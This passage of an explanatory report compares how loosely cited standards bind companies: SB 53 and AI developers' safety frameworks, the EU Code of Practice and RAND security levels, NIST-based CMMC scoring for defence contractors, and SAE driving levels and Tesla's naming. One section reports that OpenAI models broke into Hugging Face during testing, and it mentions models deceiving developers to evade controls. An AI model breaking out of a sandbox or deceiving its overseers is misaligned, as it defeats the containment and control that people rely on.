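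OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune. It pointed to the safety report released with the model, where it had stated that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI may have meant this all along, but it was interpreting its own standard in a separate document, just when the standard would have applied. The group argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, thought the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it.

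If OpenAI's own wording left this much room for interpretation, a loose reference to an outside standard leaves more. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

### Enforcement after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Most of the law's categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the breach itself and has since asked the state to strengthen the law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen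 the AI law it once fought*).

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. But in the introduction, the state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Both allegations closely resemble conduct that SB 53 bans.

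Unfair competition law may suit such a case better. Under it, the state generally has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, and good faith is not a defence. SB 53 leaves other laws in force, so a developer whose citation of a standard falls within the good-faith exception could still face an unfair competition claim.

In the introduction, the state challenges OpenAI's fairly concrete claims that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. A court can compare these claims with what happened over the two and a half days of the attack. The state does not mention OpenAI's references to ISO or NIST there, and doing so would help it little, because neither reference is a promise that a sandbox will hold.

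Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reported that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If the state wins, the case will show that developers can be liable for what they say about safety, but it will not settle what "aligned with" means.

### One document for the law and another for the company

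Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that reflects its view of best practice, even where that view "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what the law requires. OpenAI did much the same in May 2026, when it designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53 and kept the Preparedness Framework as its own policy.

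The documents in each pair use different ideas of catastrophe. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to large-scale harm in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading control.

| Document | Harm it describes | Status |
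|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Law |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses | OpenAI's framework under SB 53 |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Voluntary |
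| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | The most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Voluntary |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" rather than adopting any statutory definition. In the footnote explaining this, Anthropic gives SB 53 as an example of a law that defines the term differently and says that it addresses such requirements elsewhere.

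In this footnote, Anthropic is being candid more than it is redefining the term. Anthropic had used the term since 2023, and California's legislature gave it a new, more precise meaning two years later. The footnote is also in the introduction, so readers see it before any of the commitments. Anthropic is clearer about this term than about "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

If no person is supervising the model, a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage is a catastrophe under SB 53 but probably not under Anthropic's policy. If Anthropic wrote in a voluntary report that catastrophic risk from its models was very low, the statement could therefore be true by the policy's definition and false by the law's. SB 53's ban on misleading statements uses the law's definition, wherever the company makes the statement. The footnote would help Anthropic show good faith, but journalists who quote the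 statement will seldom include the footnote.

OpenAI is less clear. It writes that the *Preparedness Framework* "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk", although it had published the current version a year earlier and could have stated the difference. It also presents the split between that framework and its governance framework as useful where its practices "go beyond current legal requirements". But a higher threshold for harm does the opposite, because fewer events reach it. An attack that killed 200 people would count under the governance framework but fall below the severe harm that the *Preparedness Framework* describes.

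OpenAI's governance framework also restates SB 53 slightly inaccurately. The law counts serious injuries, but OpenAI's summary of the threshold mentions only deaths and financial damage. OpenAI says elsewhere that it includes catastrophic risks as the law defines them, so the omission probably has no legal effect. But a reader who saw only the summary would think that an accident that seriously injured 60 people and killed none was outside the definition.

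SB 53 makes it more important which document contains a promise about a cited standard, because it penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its "frontier AI framework". Anthropic's voluntary policy contains its recommendation of security roughly in line with RAND SL4 and its few binding commitments about competitors. OpenAI lists 16 security practices for its most capable models in the *Preparedness Framework*. If either company broke one of these promises, it could argue that the law covers only its separate "frontier AI framework".

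That answer might fail. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and both voluntary policies seem to fit that definition, whatever their titles. OpenAI's statement that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices" also makes them harder to separate. Even if the answer succeeded, a false statement about following the voluntary policy could still violate the broader ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk.

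A company has a reasonable case for keeping a voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework. If it faces penalties for breaking the framework, it will promise only what it is sure to deliver there, and the voluntary policy gives it somewhere to set more ambitious goals. But Anthropic welcomed SB 53 because the law would ensure that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to reach demanding security levels regardless of what competitors did. It did this openly, with a changelog and a long explanation, but if only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, the law would have allowed it to drop the promise quietly.

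### The EU Code of Practice and RAND SL3

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to protect both the models and the hardware they run on with adequate cybersecurity. It doesn't define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, fills in some of the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused.

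The third draft of the EU Code, from March 2025, would have committed signatories to security that met at least the goal of RAND SL3 or an equivalent. Google had done much the same a month earlier, when it adopted RAND's goals without its measures. The drafters put the word "goal" in the commitment itself rather than in a footnote, and they also listed their own security measures.

The final text of July 2025 has no RAND level in its security goal. Each signatory must define its own goal by specifying which attackers its defences should stop. These must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any others the signatory expects. The goal must also take account of its models' current and expected capabilities.

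| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the security goal | The drafters | The developer |
| Minimum | RAND SL3's goal or an equivalent | Must cover non-state outsiders and insiders |
| Strength of attacker | As RAND defines it for SL3 | The developer decides |
| Measures | The Code's own | The Code's own, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives |

The final Code is clearly weaker on the security goal. A signatory could in principle set a goal of stopping only criminals less capable than the attackers RAND describes for SL3. The goal must mention insiders, but it is unclear from the text whether it can leave out the employees with the most access, as Anthropic's ASL-3 does.

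The measures make up for some of this. An appendix to the final Code lists security objectives and specific ways to achieve them, such as encrypting the weights and keeping a register of every device that stores them. A signatory may depart from a listed measure if an alternative achieves the same objective. RAND similarly advises security teams to use its lists to inform their decisions, but the Code also obliges signatories to replace any measure they leave out. The final Code gives no level, but an inspector would probably find its list more useful than the RAND level in Google's framework, which has no list of measures for SL2.

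There were good reasons to remove the reference to RAND. The Code helps companies show compliance with European law, so citing RAND's levels in it would have gone against RAND's caveat about using them as a standard. The reference would also have become outdated when SL3 was later renamed WSL3. But the drafters could have dropped the label and kept the description of the attackers. RAND's goals can be tested because they specify the attacking team's size, budget and time, and the final Code includes none of these.

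METR has written two template frameworks for developers to adapt, one based on each text. A company that used the first could have copied a RAND level into its security goal, while a company that uses the second has to write its own goal.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also the public summary of the fuller framework it keeps under the Code. Its four headings for security measures, such as "Hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", follow the Code's appendix almost word for word, so the Code's influence is much easier to see than NIST's. But the public security section mentions insiders only as a heading for some of its measures and doesn't describe the outside attackers it aims to stop. The fuller framework may describe them, but outside readers can't compare OpenAI's security goal with RAND SL3 or with a competitor's goal.

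### Harmonised standards

The Code is meant to be used until the EU has harmonised standards for the same duties. A European standards body writes a harmonised standard at the Commission's request to give technical detail to a law. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

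This makes the exact text matter in a way it doesn't when a developer cites NIST. The reference in the Official Journal identifies a particular edition. The standard normally has an annex that maps its clauses to the articles of the law, whereas OpenAI's references to NIST and ISO have no such mapping. The Commission can also publish a reference with a restriction if part of a standard falls short of the law. The EU's Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it held that the public has an overriding interest in being able to read them.

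Companies can still adopt a harmonised standard in part. Under the AI Act, a company that conforms to a standard "or parts thereof" is presumed to comply with the law, but only for the requirements those parts cover. If it follows a standard's clauses on testing but ignores those on record-keeping, it gets the presumption for testing and must prove by other means that its records satisfy the law. Calling itself "aligned with" the whole standard does not extend the presumption, which depends on what the company has done.

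These rules have had little practical effect on AI so far because the standards are late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline, and by the end of that year no standard for the AI Act had reached the Official Journal. prEN 18286, on quality management, was the first to go out for public comment, in October 2025. The standards bodies wrote it specifically for the act because ISO 42001 mainly covers how an organisation manages its own risks, while the act concerns harm to people's health, safety and rights. In November, the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk AI systems, largely because companies did not yet have standards to follow.

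Those first standards cover high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, not the security of frontier model weights. An ISO 42001 certificate does not give a company the presumption, however thorough the audit was.

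## Defence contractors and NIST's cybersecurity rules

The Pentagon makes NIST documents binding by writing them into its contracts, much as the EU gives a harmonised standard legal force by citing it in the Official Journal. Since 2017, American defence contractors that hold certain sensitive information have had to follow NIST SP 800-171, whose measures RAND includes in its SL3 benchmark. For most of that time, contractors have assessed their own compliance, and audits have found serious gaps. The Pentagon spent six years preparing to require outside assessments, then suspended the plan in July 2026, four months before they were due to become widespread.

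### How the standard became binding

NIST SP 800-171 covers the protection of "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but which the government restricts, such as technical drawings of a weapon part. Revision 2 lists 110 security requirements. Some are close to goals, such as limiting access to authorised users, while others name a specific measure, such as multi-factor authentication. An assessor can determine whether each requirement is met, which is not possible with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

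NIST only recommends these requirements and has no power over contractors. The Pentagon makes them binding through a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. A contractor that accepts the clause must implement the requirements, report cyber incidents and pass the same duties on to subcontractors that handle the information. About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. Those that hold only routine contract information must meet just 15 requirements.

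Contractors can't choose which revision to follow. The clause originally required whichever one was current when the government invited bids, so just before NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024, the Pentagon issued an exception that kept contractors on Revision 2. The Pentagon had still not adopted Revision 3 when GAO reported in March 2026.

Contractors can sometimes depart from individual requirements. Under the *CMMC Scoring Methodology* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), an assessor counts a requirement as met if the Pentagon's chief information officer has agreed that an alternative measure is equally effective. The contractor must include that decision in its security plan. Google's framework also allows exceptions, but Google itself decides whether security below the recommended level is adequate.

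### How the score works

Since late 2020, contractors have had to score themselves against the 110 requirements and post the result in a Pentagon database. They start with 110 points and subtract some for every requirement they don't meet:

- 5 points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of the protected information
- 3 points if its effect on security is specific and confined
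- 1 point if its effect is limited or indirect

A company can get partial credit for only two requirements, multi-factor authentication and encryption. By SSE's count, 44 requirements are worth 5 points each, 14 are worth 3 and 51 are worth 1. A company that met none of these would lose 313 points and score −203. The remaining requirement, a written security plan, has no point value because an assessor can't complete an assessment without one.

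Suppose a small machine shop has a security plan and meets 105 of the 110 requirements. It has these gaps:

| Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Nobody scans the systems for known vulnerabilities | 5 |
| Staff accounts have more access than their jobs need | 3 |
| Only administrators and remote users have multi-factor authentication | 3 |
| The shop encrypts its drawings with a product that has not passed NIST's validation programme | 3 |
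| Staff have never tested their plan for responding to an attack | 1 |

The shop loses 15 points and scores 95, but it would not earn even a conditional certificate under the Pentagon's certification rules. Those rules give a company 180 days to fix its remaining gaps only if it scores at least 88 and the gaps are minor. Unvalidated encryption is the only three-point gap a company may fix later. The missing scans, the excess access and the incomplete authentication would each disqualify the shop.

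Contractors still report their own scores, and the Pentagon normally accepts them without checking. But getting a score wrong is much riskier than misusing a phrase such as "aligned with NIST", because anyone with access to the systems can assess the same 110 items and arrive at a different number.

### MORSECORP: 104 or −142

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts software company with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021, which left room for at most six minor gaps. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

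These dates and scores come from the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, and MORSECORP admitted them in the settlement. According to The Record, the consultant found that the company was failing 78 per cent of NIST's requirements, or about 86 of the 110.

The case arose under the False Claims Act, which penalises those who knowingly make false claims for government money. A contractor can be liable under the act even if no hacker gets in, and the Department of Justice mentions no theft of data. Private individuals can bring a case on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. The whistleblower, MORSECORP's head of security, filed the complaint in January 2023, according to Foley & Lardner (2025). He received $851,000 of the $4.6 million. California's ban on misleading statements about AI risk does not offer employees such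 a reward.

MORSECORP also admitted that until January 2021 it had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems. The contracts required all of NIST's controls, so the company would have been in breach even if it had never reported a score. But because it had reported one, the government could point to a specific false statement and to a later date on which the company clearly knew the score was wrong. *For Better or MORSE* (Byers, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes the settlement as the first based on a contractor's failure to update its score after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

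Other organisations have settled similar cases:

- Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought the Raytheon business involved, agreed in May 2025 to pay $8.4 million over an internal network that Raytheon had used for defence work. The government alleged that the network lacked required controls.
- Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000, a sum reported in Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*. The government alleged that the university had posted a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist, instead of scoring the laboratory that did the work.
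- A contractor that supports the military's health system agreed to pay $11 million in February 2025, as The Record reported.

Raytheon and Georgia Tech settled without admitting liability. If the allegation against Georgia Tech was right, its score was misleading mainly because of its scope. An ISO 27001 certificate can mislead in the same way.

Contractors may reasonably think they are unlikely to face such a case. MORSECORP's settlement was only the ninth over cybersecurity since the Justice Department began its enforcement initiative in 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025), and the third to focus on NIST's controls. The case also depended on an insider who was willing to sue.

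### "Equivalent" to FedRAMP Moderate

Many contractors keep their email and files with an outside cloud provider. If those files include protected defence information, the contract clause obliges the contractor to "require and ensure" that the provider's security is "equivalent" to the FedRAMP Moderate baseline, the set of controls for cloud services that handle moderately sensitive federal data. A provider with FedRAMP authorisation at that level meets this requirement, so the dispute was over providers without it.

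For years the Pentagon did not define "equivalent". A provider could decide that its own controls were close enough to the baseline and advertise them as equivalent, and a small contractor had little means of checking. The Pentagon defined the term in a December 2023 memo. An unauthorised provider now has to meet every control in the baseline, and an assessor recognised by FedRAMP has to confirm that it does.

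The memo's definition of "equivalent" is stricter in one respect than FedRAMP itself. PreVeil, which sells encrypted email and file storage to defence contractors, points out that authorised services may have known weaknesses they are still fixing, whereas the memo allows an "equivalent" service none. A provider without authorisation would therefore fail the equivalence test over a minor gap that an authorised competitor could have without losing its authorisation.

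PreVeil has a commercial interest in a looser rule, but the current rule is odd. It has some justification, because the government keeps monitoring the services it has authorised and has no such control over the others. PreVeil proposes that government assessors use their judgement on less critical controls and certify each service centrally, so that providers would no longer have to send their full security files to thousands of customers.

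The vagueness of "equivalent" did not protect MORSECORP. The company admitted using an outside email host from January 2018 to September 2022 without requiring and ensuring equivalent security, and that period came before the memo. A contractor that had seriously compared the security and reached a debatable answer would have had a better defence.

"Equivalent" was at first about as loose as Anthropic's "roughly in line with RAND SL4". But the Pentagon, as the customer, could later set the word's meaning, while RAND cannot impose a definition on developers that cite its levels.

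### "FIPS compliant" and "FIPS validated"

One of the 110 requirements is that the encryption protecting controlled information must be "FIPS-validated", meaning validated under FIPS 140, the federal standard for cryptographic modules. A module is the hardware or software that does the encrypting. An accredited laboratory tests a particular version of the module, and if it passes, NIST and its Canadian partner agency issue a certificate and add it to a public list, where buyers can look up its number.

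Sellers also advertise products as "FIPS compliant". This usually means the product uses NIST-approved algorithms, but its module may have no certificate. A contractor who reads "compliant" as "validated" will fail the requirement without knowing it. Such a product may still be secure, but a good algorithm gives little protection if the software around it generates predictable keys or leaves them in memory, and testing can catch such faults.

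NIST treats information protected by unvalidated encryption as unencrypted. The Pentagon openly softened this position in a published regulation. Under its scoring rule, a contractor loses 5 points for having no encryption but only 3 for having encryption that isn't validated.

Requiring validation also has a drawback. The certificate covers a specific version of the software, so it may not cover a later version that fixes a security hole. If it doesn't, the contractor has to choose between certified software with a known hole and safer software without a certificate. The Pentagon's certification rules can treat such a patch as a "temporary deficiency", and an assessor can count the requirement as met if the company has a proper plan to correct the deficiency.

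### The shift to outside assessors, and the pause

In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently implement the rules for protecting controlled information. The Pentagon responded in 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Companies complained that the first version was complex and expensive, so the Pentagon simplified it. It finalised the new programme in 2024 and began adding it to contracts on 10 November 2025. For most contractors, CMMC only adds a check that they meet existing security requirements, though Level 3 also adds new ones.

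| CMMC level | Requirements | Planned check | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: routine contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year | No change |
| 2: controlled unclassified information | 110 | Accredited outside assessor every three years if the information is defence-related; otherwise self-assessment | Self-assessment, with some government-led checks |
| 3: the most critical controlled information | 134 | Government assessors every three years | Pentagon is removing the assessment from contracts |

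During the first year, contractors could meet the new contract terms by assessing themselves. The next phase, due to start on 10 November 2026, would have made outside assessments a common condition of Level 2 contracts. The Pentagon suspended that phase on 13 July in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026). It also told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from current solicitations and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). The clause that imposes NIST's requirements stayed in force.

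Cost was the main objection. The Pentagon had estimated that an initial Level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, with about $31,000 going to the assessor and the rest to preparation and staff time. The Small Business Administration put the total at up to about $594,000. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes much of the gap to the Pentagon leaving out the cost of the security measures themselves, on the ground that contractors should have had them since 2017.

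That is a fair answer to a company that had been reporting a high score, but less fair to one that never needed the measures. CSIS found that large contractors were demanding Level 2 from small suppliers that did not handle controlled information, in case they might later. Companies also complained that the government marks such information inconsistently, which leaves them unsure which systems an assessor would examine.

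There were also too few assessors. By December 2025 the programme had 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. In its 2024 rule, the Pentagon had estimated that about 77,000 companies would eventually need an outside Level 2 assessment. If all of them sought one, each firm would have to assess more than 800 companies every three years, or about five a week. The Pentagon phased in the requirement to give the market time to grow, but GAO found that it had not documented what it would do if the market did not grow enough. Officials said they could issue waivers, and GAO warned that too many could defeat the programme's purpose.

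The pause drew some criticism. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposed any loosening of the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has a stake in the outcome, defended outside verification but accepted that the programme should cut duplicate paperwork. In *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (2026), the lawyers Ramish and Prince argued that contractors may now face greater legal risk because the government will scrutinise their own statements more closely.

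Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's task force set out possible next steps in October. According to *CMMC Pause*, a summary by the security vendor Hive Systems, these included clearer guidance for assessors, a move to Revision 3 and a narrower restart of the suspended phase. They were still only options at the end of that month.

### Evidence that outside assessment changed practice

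It is fairly clear that self-assessment worked badly. The inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten violating NIST's requirements. The sample is small, but the result fits the findings from 2019 and the 246-point error at MORSECORP.

There is much less evidence that outside assessment makes companies more secure. MORSECORP's consultant found that the company's score was false, yet the company left it in place for almost a year. Its security may have improved before then. The Department of Justice says that the company had not fully implemented the controls "from January 2018 to February 2023". This could mean that it closed the gaps within seven months of the consultant's report, before the subpoena arrived, or only that the settlement's account stops in February 2023. A hired consultant also reports to the client, whereas a CMMC assessor's results go into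 a Pentagon system, so a company could not withhold a bad result in the same way.

The contractors' complaints about cost are probably the best evidence that the prospect of an outside check changed their behaviour. The Pentagon asked industry for comments after the pause, and many of the costs that companies listed were for software, specialised systems and documentation, according to Hive Systems. Their contracts had already required much of this for years, so if companies bought it because an assessment was coming, the assessment changed more than their paperwork. But some of these costs recur every year even at companies that had always complied, and the comments don't show how many companies were catching up.

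Surveys don't settle the matter either. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reported on two from August 2026 by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which sell compliance products or services to contractors and so benefit when contractors look unprepared. GAO examined how well the Pentagon had planned the programme, not whether assessed companies were harder to break into. The pause will make it harder to compare assessed companies with unassessed ones, since fewer will now be assessed.

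Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the pause partly by arguing that "Compliance doesn't equal security" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She objected that an assessment captures a company's security at one moment and that CMMC ignores the machinery on factory floors. Both criticisms are reasonable, but they apply at least as much to the self-assessments that the Pentagon kept, which use the same 110 requirements without an independent check of the answers.

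Some contractors already get a more direct test. The National Security Agency offers them free automated penetration testing, which imitates an attacker to look for weaknesses. More than 500 participants had signed up by August 2025, a small fraction of the companies that hold controlled information.

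## Driving automation levels: how "Level 2+" appeared

Carmakers cite SAE J3016, a scale that sorts driving features into six numbered levels. It contains no requirements, whereas a defence contractor can score itself against NIST's 110 requirements and get a number that others can dispute. SAE International, a professional body of engineers, first published J3016 in 2014. About four years later, suppliers began to advertise "Level 2+", which is not one of the six.

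### Who watches the road

SAE splits driving into three tasks: steering and controlling speed, watching for hazards and responding to them, and taking over when something goes wrong. A feature's level depends mainly on whether the driver or the system does each one. The table follows the April 2021 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, which SAE wrote with ISO.

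| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1: Driver Assistance | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver |
| 2: Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person in the car, when it asks |
| 4: High Driving Automation | System | System | System, under limited conditions |
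| 5: Full Driving Automation | System | System | System, wherever a person could drive |

At Level 2, the driver has to watch the road constantly and may have to correct the car without warning. At Level 3, the car monitors the road, and the person in the driver's seat can look away until the car signals them to take over. SAE's example of Level 3 is a feature that does all the driving in slow, stop-and-go motorway traffic. A driver who reads in such traffic is using the Level 3 feature as intended, but would be failing to supervise the car at Level 2, even if it made no mistakes.

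The manufacturer assigns the level. SAE writes that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, because the level expresses what the designers intend the human to do. The "Level 2" label is still useful, since buyers can learn from it who is supposed to be watching. Outsiders can dispute the level by showing that the feature relies on a person where the definition says it shouldn't. But SAE adds that failing to meet a level's definition doesn't make a feature "non-compliant" or "unsafe".

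SAE explicitly rules out intermediate levels. It calls its levels "nominal", which means that the numbers work as names, like bus route numbers, and that Level 4 isn't "better" than Level 2. It gives 2.5 and 4.7 as examples of incorrect labels because "qualified or fractional levels would render the meaning of the levels ambiguous", and the plus sign in "Level 2+" is such a qualifier.

### Where the plus came from

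Mobileye, an Israeli maker of cameras and chips for driver assistance, says in *Understanding L2+ in Five Questions* (2020) that its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, coined the term "L2+" and that the company introduced it at the CES electronics show in 2018. The plus stood for the addition of detailed road maps, which Mobileye had developed for driverless cars using data that ordinary cars collect. In 2017 it realised that it could use these maps for driver assistance too. With them, a car could stay in its lane where the markings were faint or missing, and could offer hands-free driving on motorways. Mobileye described this as "in between Level 2 and Level 3", but also as "still technically in the driver-assist realm".

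At the same show a year later, NVIDIA (2019) launched what it called the "world's first commercially available Level 2+ automated driving system". SemiWiki, a site that covers the chip industry, blames this launch for opening a "Pandora's box", although Mobileye's claim to the term is a year older. NVIDIA used the plus to mean a powerful processor that combined data from several sets of sensors and monitored the driver. The suppliers Continental and ZF announced Level 2+ products based on the system, and Volvo Cars had already chosen NVIDIA's technology for its own "Level 2+ vehicles", according to NVIDIA's *Leveling Up* (2019).

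Within about a year, the term had two meanings, each matching what the company using it had to sell. NVIDIA's announcement also used two other terms in ways that conflict with J3016. SAE reserves "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, and it avoids "self-driving" because people apply that word to everything from a car with no driver to one that does only part of the driving.

The origin of the second plus is less clear. "Level 2++" usually means that the car can follow a route through city streets as well as on motorways while the driver supervises. Just Auto's *Why L2++ might be the bridge between hype and reality* (2026) presents it as a possible step towards autonomous vehicles. Thairath Online's *Update on SAE Levels* (2026), an explainer from a Thai news site, credits SAE with six levels but lists Level 2++ beside them as "a new standard for high-end personal vehicles", so some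 readers now see it presented as part of the official scale. Its examples are Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which handles city streets, and Ford's BlueCruise, which began as a hands-free system for mapped motorways, although the label was supposed to distinguish between such systems.

Barbara Wendling, who chaired SAE's J3016 committee, responded in an interview, SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), that there was no such thing as Level 2-Plus: "There are no in-betweens!" She argued that a company can't say its car does all the driving "except sometimes it screws up", because the driver then has to keep watching and the feature is still Level 2. She expected marketing people to "play games with names" but thought technical people would know the difference. That doesn't help car buyers much, and she acknowledged that J3016 is "not really aimed at the general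 public".

SAE can't stop anyone from using "Level 2+", because J3016 is voluntary, but it has made its own wording plainer. The September 2026 edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), changes the short description of Level 2 from "Partial Driving Automation" to "Driver support for steering AND speed, with continual driver supervision necessary". The scale still runs from 0 to 5.

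### The case for a plus

Level 2 covers systems with very different abilities, because SAE sets a minimum for each level but no maximum. A car that holds its lane on a motorway and keeps its distance from the car in front is Level 2, and so is one that drives from home to the office through junctions and roundabouts while its owner watches. A buyer choosing between them learns almost nothing from the level. The Chinese motoring journalist 王 (2026) complains in *L2强标落地* that some cars sold as "L2" could only centre themselves in a lane, and that buyers had trouble telling them from more capable ones.

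A company that advertises "Level 2+" is also being honest in one respect, because it doesn't claim Level 3, and a reader who knows the levels can work out that the driver must still watch the road.

The number in "Level 2+" describes what the driver has to do. The plus describes how capable the car is, but it suggests that the driver has a little less to do. Suppose one Level 2 system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 kilometres and another every 10,000. The second is far better, but its driver has the same duty and will probably find it harder to perform after weeks without a mistake. *卖车时叫“智能驾驶”，出事后为什么只剩“辅助驾驶”？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), argues that the steadier the system is, the more drivers trust it and the worse they monitor it.

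Instead of "Level 2+", carmakers could write "Level 2, hands-free on mapped motorways, driver must watch the road". This is longer, but buyers would know what they are paying for. Noronha (2026), in *Different levels of ADAS explained*, warns Indian buyers that they can easily get confused when manufacturers throw around terms such as Level 2+.

Companies also have a commercial reason to call a car Level 2+ rather than Level 3. The label can make the car sound nearly autonomous while the driver remains responsible. Mobileye notes that liability shifts from the driver to the system between Levels 2 and 3, though it says this is a simplification.

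### Tesla's names

Tesla got a similar effect from its product names. It has used "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. The second closely resembles "Full Driving Automation", which was SAE's name for Level 5 until the latest edition of its standard.

Tesla made much more modest claims to regulators. In late 2020, its lawyers told the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that both systems were Level 2 and that they expected the feature for city streets to stay at Level 2 even in its final release. The classification mattered because Level 2 systems are not subject to the DMV's rules for testing autonomous vehicles on public roads, which require companies to get a permit and report how often a human has to take over.

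Tesla's classification was correct under SAE's definitions. The manufacturer decides the driver's role, and Tesla told its drivers to keep watching. Wendling also described Autopilot as Level 2. But Tesla gave this classification in letters that few customers would ever read, while the product's name implied something else.

The DMV formally accused Tesla of misleading advertising in July 2022. It argued that Tesla's disclaimers about supervision contradicted the names and did not fix the problem. Tesla argued in its defence that the DMV had known about both names for years, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). After a five-day hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge ruled against Tesla. The judge wrote that its naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to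 mislead consumers", and proposed suspending its licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days.

On 16 December 2025, the DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company time to correct its marketing before a one-month suspension of its right to sell cars would begin. The department's director, Steve Gordon, said it was asking Tesla to "properly brand these vehicles", as the company had done in other markets (Transport Topics, *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*). In China, for example, Tesla's manual calls the function "FSD intelligent assisted driving" (虎嗅网).

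By 17 February 2026, Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and so avoided the suspension, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla had already changed the term "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. The DMV got the changes it asked for more than three years after its accusation and over eleven years after Tesla first used the name "Autopilot".

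Customers who say the claims misled them have had less success. In October 2026, an appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian buyers sue Tesla as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Suing alone may cost a buyer more than they could recover for one car's software.

### What drivers infer from a name

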